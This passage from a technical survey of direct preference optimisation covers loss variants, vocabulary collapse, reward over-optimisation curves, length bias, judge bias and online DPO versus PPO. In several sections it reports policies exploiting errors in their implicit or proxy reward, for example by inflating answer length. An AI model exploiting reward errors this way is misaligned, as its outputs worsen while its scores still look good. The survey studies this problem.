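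The last row of the table shows that SquaredPO does not rule out the opening example. But its loss there is already close to zero, so further training can reduce it only slightly. To reach the same loss, DPO would have to widen the odds from 10 to 1 to about $10^{25}$ to 1. SquaredPO's main advantage is its guarantee, as Pipano and colleagues report only that it performs competitively with DPO.

### Separate control of the two updates

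DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$ below 1, which weakens the downward push without changing the upward one. In the earlier gradient example, $f=0.8$ reduces the drag on the chosen answer from 1.2 to 0.96. This is less than the answer's own upward push of 1, so its probability no longer falls. The drawback is a smaller gap between the two answers. A factor above 1 has the opposite effect, and Llama-3-8B soon wrote unreadable text when trained with $f=1.05$.

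The gains in quality are uncertain. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of $f$, some of which changed during training. On MT-Bench, seven beat DPO for Llama-3-8B (the best scored 6.74, against 6.51 for DPO) and three did for Qwen2-7B (7.04 against 6.88). Picking the best of 16 settings exaggerates the benefit. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge saw a reference answer from the dataset and had to reward closeness to it, which is what DPO-Shift trains for.

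Yan and colleagues tried a similar idea, Flex-DPO, which gives the chosen and rejected answers separate $\beta$ values. On a poetry task, lowering the rejected answer's $\beta$ below 0.1 helped, but only down to about 0.08. They suspect that lower values make the method simply imitate the chosen answers.

Chen, Wu and colleagues set the balance automatically. They show that the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls if the weight of the upward push, divided by that of the downward push, lies between

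$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two gradients, if positive. In the gradient example this range runs from 1.2 to 3.3, and DPO, whose ratio is always 1, lies just below it. Their reward calibration rescales the pushes during training so that the ratio stays near the middle, here 2. It estimates the gradient lengths from the last layer only and added less than half an hour to an 11-hour run.

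For Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%. Most of this gain arose because the baseline had failed. Without calibration, the DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a four-way multiple-choice test, which is no better than guessing. SimPO averaged 36.4% without calibration. The DPO baseline did as well as the other models on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, scoring 37.6%, so it is unclear what went wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 0.5 points. Calibration seems to protect against a bad run but help little when training already works.

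### Vocabulary collapse

Li and colleagues found in 2026 that a related process can end with a model repeating one word. They trained base models from 17 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to rank lists of four answers about driving decisions. Their loss scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, whereas DPO sums the log-ratios of all tokens. Models from 14 of the 17 families collapsed. Llama-2-7B put the best answer first on 99.5% of new lists, but 96% of the texts it wrote were degenerate, mostly repetitions of the fragment "textt".

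The probabilities fell because the hidden representations shifted in nearly the same way for every prompt, position and answer. In four collapsing runs, this shift lowered the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 on average. The loss depends only on the gap, so it barely penalised the shift. Adding the shift to the base model, without training it, reproduced the collapse, whereas random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the word scores of the collapsed Llama-2 model reduced degenerate texts from 100% to 0% on 60 new prompts. This is not the squeezing effect, because the fragments that became most likely were usually ones to which the base model had given extremely low probability.

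Standard DPO produced a smaller shift and did not collapse. The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, with win rates against the base model as judged by a reward model.

| Loss | Training budget | Gap per token at which training nearly stops | Degenerate texts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | Usual | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | Usual | 42 | 99% | 26% |
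| SimPO, all parameters trained | Usual | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | Triple | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO at beta 0.1 | Usual | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO at beta 0.1 | Triple | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how long each loss keeps widening the gap between the two answers. Training on a pair nearly stops once its scaled gap reaches about 5. DPO spreads this gap over a whole answer, about 182 tokens here, so each token needs to contribute only 0.3. The second row shows that the reference model offers no protection. By the same formula, training with Olmo 3's length-normalised DPO loss, which has a $\beta$ of 5, would nearly stop at a gap of about 1 per token, between standard DPO and SimPO.

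Methods that protect the chosen answer's probability did not remove the cause. With the per-token loss and triple the budget, DPO-Positive and an imitation loss still left 71% to 81% of the displaced probability on one rare token, although only 2% of texts were degenerate with the imitation loss. Penalising the shared shift and hiding it from the loss kept the largest share on any one token at 20% or less in four models and barely reduced ranking accuracy. Most of these results come from a single run per setting.

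Unlike ranking accuracy, the shift also gives early warning of a collapse. The team checked nine model families every 50 steps. In seven of them, the token that later took over was among the eight tokens the shift favoured most before the collapse, in one case 1,200 steps before it.

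## What does over-optimisation look like in experiments?

Over-optimisation is usually hard to notice because the answers stay fluent and the training loss keeps improving even as the answers get worse. Researchers detect it by plotting a separate measure of answer quality against the policy's distance from the reference model.

### A gold reward model in place of people

The standard measurements come from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human annotators. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's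 answers with the gold model.

They optimised either with PPO or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Both ways, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

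The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, the gain is 1.0 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 1.8 at a divergence of 20, falls to 0.8 at 100 and reaches zero just before 150. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

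Noise in the proxy alone does not explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Optimisation then selects partly for noise, so a proxy gain of 2 brings a gold gain of only 1 on average, but the average gold score never falls. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows on answers unlike the training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that proxy errors do more damage as the KL penalty weakens. This happens because, in the formula for the optimal policy, scoring an answer 0.5 too high multiplies its weight by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is 1.6 at $\beta=1$ and 148 at $\beta=0.1$.

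The same paper disputes that the best possible gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. It proves that, with a perfect reward, the gain is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the policy and the reference model. For small changes, the gain still grows roughly with the square root, so the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve is still approximately correct.

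Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak gold score. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training a proxy for four passes over the same labels rather than one made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the law does not specify how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. A KL penalty acted only like early stopping, making the gold score level off sooner without improving it at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

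### The Pythia experiments

DPO has no separate proxy whose score researchers could compare with a gold score. In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues therefore replaced the gold score with a win rate, which was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary of a Reddit post to the one in the dataset.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$, for 63 combinations in total. Each model first learned to write summaries by imitation, then made one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs. The researchers measured win rates on 256 new posts at four points during training and again at the end. They sampled summaries at a temperature of 1 and randomised the order in which GPT-4 read the two summaries.

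With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose penalties, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch. At 128 pairs per step, that quarter is about 180 of the 719 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. After these runs peaked, the KL divergence kept increasing and the summaries got worse.

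Ordinary over-fitting, in which a model is trained on the same examples many times and memorises them, does not explain the fall, because these models were trained on each pair only once. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to probability moving to answers outside the data, which the loss does not prevent.

A win rate measured on 256 posts has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so no single dip between neighbouring checkpoints is reliable. The evidence is that the same rise and fall in win rate recurs across losses, model sizes and penalties. It also appeared when the team trained Gemma2-2b on HH-RLHF with DPO and SLiC, so it is not limited to Pythia or to summaries.

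### Model size and the choice of loss

At the same $\beta$, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved further from its reference model than the larger models did, had lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation.

This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But they used the same reward model for both policies. In DPO the policy also supplies the reward, so a larger network improves both the policy and the reward. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models allowed a higher peak, which fits the Pythia results.

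IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, and it showed little or none with the largest model. This supports the argument for a finite target. But comparing the losses at equal $\beta$ would exaggerate IPO's advantage, because the same $\beta$ imposes a different penalty in each loss. Comparing whole curves of win rate against KL divergence is fairer, and on these IPO still did better with the largest model.

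### How well the formula fits

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to their results, using the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, and Gao and colleagues had found that form for best-of-$n$ sampling. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they are not enough to determine which formula describes it. The fit also does not show that DPO over-optimises for the same reason as PPO, since many processes could produce a curve of this shape.

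A developer also cannot use the formula to predict where the peak will be, because its constants have to come from training runs that have already gone past the peak.

### Why the loss does not show when to stop

In pretraining, a lower loss on new text generally means a better model, so developers can watch the loss and stop when it levels off. Rafailov and colleagues found that this does not work for direct alignment algorithms. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward correlated much with the win rate. For IPO, models with higher accuracy had a slightly higher win rate, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and there was no correlation among models of the same size.

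Loss and accuracy are measured on answers the model didn't write, whereas the win rate is measured on its own answers. However, *Preference learning made easy* (2025) found that a lower training loss was associated with a higher test win rate for objectives that directly maximise a win rate under a KL penalty. For these objectives, training loss predicted the test win rate better than $\beta$ or the quality of the preference classifier did.

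In the DPO runs of Barla and colleagues, higher validation loss even tended to accompany better win rates. One possible reason is that the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A pair that the model ranks against its label by a gap of 5 adds about as much loss as seven pairs it ranks equally, so a few wrong labels can raise the average while the answers are still improving.

The sign of the implicit reward on the chosen answers is not a reliable guide either, although it was the better one in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. In the Pythia runs, the win rate first rose as this reward became more negative, and fell only later. Rejecting every checkpoint with a negative reward would have discarded the useful part of training.

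The tool-calling experiments also show why one average score may not be enough. Of three DPO settings the paper describes, one improved the agent on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another reduced its banking score to 0.01, and the third made it lose its ability to do airline and retail tasks.

Developers can also limit the KL divergence, which they can estimate from the policy's own answers without labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, suggests that fixed KL distances make the trade-off easier to manage in direct methods. Developers still need to test the limit for each project, because the Pythia curves differed with model size and loss. Gao and colleagues also warn against using the KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, because PPO both improved and over-optimised the answers at far larger divergences than best-of-$n$ sampling did.

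Judging samples from several checkpoints is more direct, but it introduces a selection effect. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and a developer tests each on a different set of 256 prompts. By chance alone, the highest-scoring checkpoint will look three to four percentage points better than it is, on average. To estimate its quality fairly, the developer needs to test it again on new prompts.

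### Answers that keep getting longer

Length is the best-measured feature that DPO exploits. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on two datasets in which people slightly favoured longer answers. Chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in HH-RLHF, while the averages in the Reddit data were 38 and 35. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer still.

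In a dialogue run at $\beta=0.1$, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, again judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two epochs, the answers kept growing and the policy kept drifting, but the win rate didn't improve further.

Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the models' own answers. A developer who tested the reward for length bias on the preference data would therefore have found almost none. Park and colleagues conclude that the policy exploits errors in its implicit reward on unfamiliar answers, much as an RLHF policy exploits errors in its reward model.

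Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token. On text sampled from the policy, the expected log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. If it averages 0.2 per token and $\beta=0.1$, a 50-token answer has an implicit reward of about 1 and a 200-token answer about 4, even if the policy has no preference for length. So the doubling of answer length is better evidence of exploitation than the regression.

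Rafailov and colleagues ran the same regression at each model size and checkpoint. Length explained more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when the policy had stayed closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest features of the data. The arithmetic effect may differ in strength between models, which complicates this interpretation too.

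### What a length penalty changes

Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward in the two-stage objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this term gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_c-\hat r_r+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. If the chosen answer is longer, length already accounts for part of the preference and the pair has less influence. At $\alpha=0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62.

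The penalty kept answers close to their original length without a significant change in win rate. Some regularised models trained with a small $\beta$ gave answers as short as those of ordinary DPO at $\beta=0.5$, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. In the two-epoch dialogue run, the regularised model improved steadily and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with less than 40% of its KL divergence.

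When Rafailov and colleagues penalised length in summarisation tests with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell, so length was not the only problem. The regularised model did better than ordinary DPO once they corrected for length, but worse when the policy stayed close to the reference model. Even with the length penalty, the loss does not directly constrain other unfamiliar answers, so the policy can still drift towards text that is bad for different reasons.

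A length penalty can also remove useful content. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that for Ling, a model with about 300 billion parameters, ordinary DPO outperformed the length-regularised version, particularly in mathematics and coding. Solutions to such problems may need to be long.

### Newer models and other tasks

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the summarisation experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. A gold reward model both labelled the preference pairs and judged the results, which avoided a problem in the Pythia study. There, people labelled the pairs but GPT-4 judged the summaries, so a model could score worse for learning preferences that GPT-4 did not share. DPO still over-optimised. At $\beta=0.01$, it peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, as did versions with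 a length penalty or an imitation loss. χPO, which uses a stronger penalty, did not over-optimise.

One method multiplies each pair's loss by a weight, which is the product of the two answers' probability ratios between the policy and the reference model. If both answers are half as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the weight is a quarter. Pairs therefore have less effect on training as the policy becomes less likely to write their answers. In the experiments, the policy stopped drifting from the reference model at a KL divergence of about 30, without the use of validation data.

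Barla and colleagues found the same rise and fall in win rate for Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, but the peak came later, after the first few epochs. This may be because they trained only small add-ons to each network, about 1% of its parameters.

| Experiment | Models | Task | Judge | When DPO did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | Dialogue | GPT-4 | Within the first 10% of an epoch |
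| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Reddit summaries | GPT-4 | Usually within the first 25% of an epoch, with loose penalties |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Reddit summaries | Gold reward model | After 30% to 40% of the data, at beta 0.01 |
| Barla and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 8B | General instructions | Language model | After the first few epochs |

The spread in the last column means that a rule such as "train for one epoch" does not transfer from one project to another.

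Some methods presented as stable also decline. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) trained models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters for several epochs and measured length-corrected win rates. SimPO's win rate fell from an early peak of about 37% to between 5% and 20%, and DPO's early gains depended heavily on $\beta$. The paper's own method reached 62% to 67% on Llama-3.2-1B within two epochs but fell to between 51% and 54% by the fifth. Because these win rates are corrected for length, longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the declines.

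Over-optimisation also occurs outside language. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025) applied preference training to models that generate the movements of several agents at once. With only one ranking for every two training examples, the model got worse as it drifted from its reference model. With more rankings, it performed better at the same KL divergence, but its performance still eventually fell as it drifted further. Gao and colleagues had found a similar benefit from extra labels in RLHF.

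### How far to trust the judges

The teams that worked with language models all relied on GPT-4, other language models or reward models, rather than people, to judge whether the later answers were worse. These judges have biases. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's judgements of models with 13 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers.

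DPO lengthens answers early in training, so some of the initial rise in win rate may reflect GPT-4's bias towards long answers rather than better answers. Later in training, the answers are longer still, but their win rate with the same judge falls. If GPT-4 favours length in those comparisons too, answer quality has declined more than the win rate shows.

The choice of judge can also change which method ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF and compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the data, judging once with a reward model and once with GPT-4.

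| Method | Win rate according to the reward model | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with an imitation loss | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

With a length penalty, DPO ranked second by the reward model's scores and last by GPT-4's. GPT-4's bias towards long answers could explain this, but so could a real loss of content in the shorter answers. Only human judgements could settle which explanation is right. Disagreements this large also affect early stopping, because the checkpoint that looks best depends on which evaluator is used.

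The other main uncertainty is whether over-optimisation persists in larger models. Rafailov and colleagues found a weaker hump at 6.9 billion parameters, which might suggest that the problem fades with size, but they lacked the computing resources to test larger models. Barla and colleagues measured declines at 7 and 8 billion parameters, which is evidence against this, at least for training that lasts several epochs. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, still call over-optimisation a critical limitation of direct methods, but note that developers continue to use these methods successfully. These can both be true because performance falls only when training continues past the peak of the hump.

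## Do fresh comparisons or a separate reward model cure these failures?

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, although the model's answers change during training. The model can come to favour answers that are not in the pairs, and the loss does not correct this. One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the model's latest answers, and another is to train an explicit reward model and optimise against it, as RLHF does. Many systems do both.

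### How online DPO works

A round of online DPO has four steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. People, a language-model judge or a reward model compare the answers.
3. The developer turns the results into preference pairs, often by marking the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, and the next round starts from the updated model.

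"Iterative DPO" usually means a few large rounds and "online DPO" many small ones, but researchers use both names loosely. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO on a fixed dataset followed by two online rounds, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model formed the pairs. *What Is Missing* (2026), a paper on rating answers, used online DPO partly because it can work without a trained reward model or a ready-made dataset of answers.

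Developers often make the updated model the new reference model as well, so $\beta$ limits only how far the model moves in each round. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7 in the first round. After three such rounds, the odds have risen 20-fold, the same increase as in a single round at $\beta=\tfrac13$.

### Which failures fresh samples can address

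Fresh samples help most with poor coverage. In an earlier example, a small error in the implicit reward moved 9.5% of the probability to an answer that no annotator had compared with anything. If the model now writes 16 answers to that prompt, there is an 80% chance that it writes that answer at least once, and a judge can mark it down. Fresh samples also replace pairs about mistakes the model no longer makes.

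Sampling is unlikely to find good answers that the model almost never writes. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct solution, 16 attempts will almost always miss it.

Cyclic preferences remain a problem too. In the 2-to-1 cycle, the policy can keep moving from one answer to the next, as it does in self-play. A reward model stops this only because it gives each answer a single score, and single scores can't represent a cycle.

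Labelling new pairs with a separate reward model can even make pooled disagreement worse. In the example where 60% of users mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, fresh labels from the same people would again slightly favour A, and so would a reward model fitted to them. If the developer always marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen, every new pair favours A, although only 60% of users do. Similarly, a judge biased towards long answers will reward length in every round.

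### DPO against PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. If both answers were safe, they preferred the more helpful one. Otherwise, they preferred the safer one. The next table shows the results from the dataset's own evaluation models. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a published model trained for the same purpose.

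| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness relative to Beaver |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.6% | −2.6 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.2 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.6 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.5 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.9 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.2 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −3.0 |
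| PPO after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.5 |

Better data alone raised DPO's safety rate by 40 percentage points, and fresh samples closed the remaining gap with PPO. Helpfulness, however, did not recover. Removing the pairs in which both answers were safe lowered it sharply, which is unsurprising because only those pairs were labelled for helpfulness.

On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO came closer to PPO. Average scores from a reward model not used in training were 0.61 for DPO, 0.68 for iterative DPO and 0.72 for PPO. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than iterative DPO's 36% of the time and worse 28% of the time, with ties in the rest.

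The largest differences appeared in programming, where test cases gave almost perfect labels. These are the results for CodeLlama-34B:

| Task | Starting model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory problems solved in five attempts | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved in five attempts | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 10 programs submitted out of 1,000 | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

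The model trained with ordinary DPO solved none of the CodeContests problems and wrote many meaningless code fragments. A biased judge cannot explain these failures. Part of the cause may be that the iterative version was not fully on-policy, because Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer when the model found no correct program for an APPS problem.

PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of the team's improvements, it reduced the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO. Getting the final result required larger batches, normalised estimates of how much better than expected each answer was, and a reference model updated slowly towards the policy. Even the tuned version did not improve the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 30.0% of introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% after.

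Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference on a broader set of tests. They trained Tülu 2 13B on five datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model, and averaged the scores across six kinds of ability. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
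| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored higher than PPO trained on any of the other four. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The safety lead came entirely from the Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO's average safety score was slightly higher.

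A better reward model did not reliably produce a better policy. Training the reward model on a mixture of datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but its overall average by only 0.6 points.

### Fresh samples against fixed data

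DPO and PPO differ in both their losses and their data. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated these two differences by running DPO both on fixed pairs and on pairs drawn from the current policy. A reward model, itself trained on fixed preference data, ranked the new answers.

Tajwar and colleagues used artificial rewards so they knew the right result. When shorter answers always got higher rewards, the best answers were rare under the reference model, and on-policy DPO learned faster and ended with a better policy than offline DPO or PPO. When the best answers had the average length of those in the dataset, all the methods did about equally well. Fresh samples therefore matter most when the policy has to move far from the reference model. They attribute on-policy DPO's lead over PPO to the strong training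 signal from lowering the probability of rejected answers, but they do not expect it to do better than PPO on every task.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, made a similar comparison with IPO on four datasets. The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. The online runs sampled new answers throughout training and labelled them with a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs as the offline runs.

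Online training achieved a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and a higher peak win rate on every dataset, although the peaks were close on two of them. Tuning cannot explain the advantage, because the team tried many settings offline and only one online. The comparison does not account for the extra computing that online training needs.

To test whether online training works better than offline training because it sees more varied answers, Tang and colleagues saved all the answers and labels from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on this data in its original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the same data worked little better than the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena. Training seems to work better when the model sees each pair while it is still likely to write such answers. When the team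 replaced IPO with simple imitation of the better answer, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so timing may matter mainly for losses that also make some answers less likely.

Offline training on pairs in which both answers came from the final online policy improved the starting model only slightly, even though those answers were of higher quality. Training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. A developer who can collect only one round of data should therefore sample from the model about to be trained, even if a stronger model writes better answers.

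Larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it. The offline policies wrote worse answers than the online ones but were better at telling chosen from rejected answers in the dataset, with accuracies of 60% to 70%, compared with under 50% for the online policies.

### Why a reward model can help without new information

In these experiments, the reward model learned from the same preference pairs as offline DPO. Its labels for new answers add no new human judgements, so such judgements cannot explain its success. Fresh human comparisons would add information, but these experiments do not measure how much that would help.

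Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a separate reward model has no advantage over optimising the policy directly on the preference pairs, provided that the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards and optimisation is perfect. This holds however few the pairs are and however poor their coverage is.

They then trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same network and used the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Everything else, including the loss and the number of training steps, stayed the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO still clearly beat offline DPO, and a round of it also improved a model already trained with offline DPO. The lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage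 points when they varied the number of human labels.

The team considered five explanations and found each one insufficient:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels add no human judgements |
| Offline DPO controls drift poorly | The gap appeared although both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the data with new prompts hardly raised the win rate |
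| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved the offline policy when one model had written all the answers |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which leaves the cause open |

The second row is the weakest. The formula for the penalty is the same in both versions, but only online DPO applies it to the policy's own answers, where drift shows up. Swamy and colleagues accept that poor control of drift contributes to the gap, but they point out that adding a real KL penalty to offline DPO, as HyPO does, has not closed the gap.

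Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple rule for good summaries from relatively few pairs, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple rule. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the pairs but correspond to no simple rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one as large as the policy.

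If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. When the team tested this with two-word summaries, a round of online DPO improved the offline policy by only about 1 percentage point. In a second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with one particular human summary, and online DPO brought no improvement.

Both results fit the prediction but have other possible explanations. Two-word answers also leave much less room for drift. And a reward model can hardly learn to predict ROUGE-L for a new post without access to the human summary, so its labels may have been poor. Razin and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory, because DPO learned to recognise valid routes through a network without learning the harder task of producing them. The theory is a plausible explanation for summaries, but nobody has shown that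 it accounts for the gap in general.

### Costs and remaining errors

Offline DPO needs much less compute than PPO, but online DPO keeps only part of this saving. Ivison and colleagues note that PPO trains an extra network to predict rewards. Online DPO doesn't need this network, but it still has to generate answers. With 16 answers for each of 100,000 prompts, one round involves generating and scoring 1.6 million answers. The survey by Liu and colleagues also lists stability as an advantage of DPO, which agrees with the damage PPO did to CodeLlama before tuning.

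A separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the online win rates also rose and then fell, though from a higher peak. The preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the answers used to train that model. New human labels on the policy's latest answers could correct this, but labelling more samples with the same model would repeat its errors.

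### What developers report using

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe DPO as one of several training stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists the usual stages as supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), DPO and reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls this order the Tülu 3 recipe. The reinforcement learning often uses checkable rewards, which need no reward model because a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

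The developers of OLMo 2 used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), they included the model's own answers in the DPO data and tried several learning rates. They then trained the best 7- and 13-billion-parameter DPO models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes the same three stages for Olmo 3 7B Think. *Olmo 3* extends the checkable rewards beyond mathematics, and the DPO data for its Instruct models include extra pairs of answers chosen for their contrast.

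Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) uses DPO as the last stage of training. Its reasoning models go through reinforcement learning first, and online DPO then improves their conversation and fit with user preferences. The developers remove the thinking from each sample before a reward model scores it, so the score depends only on the final answer. The non-reasoning versions also get online DPO.

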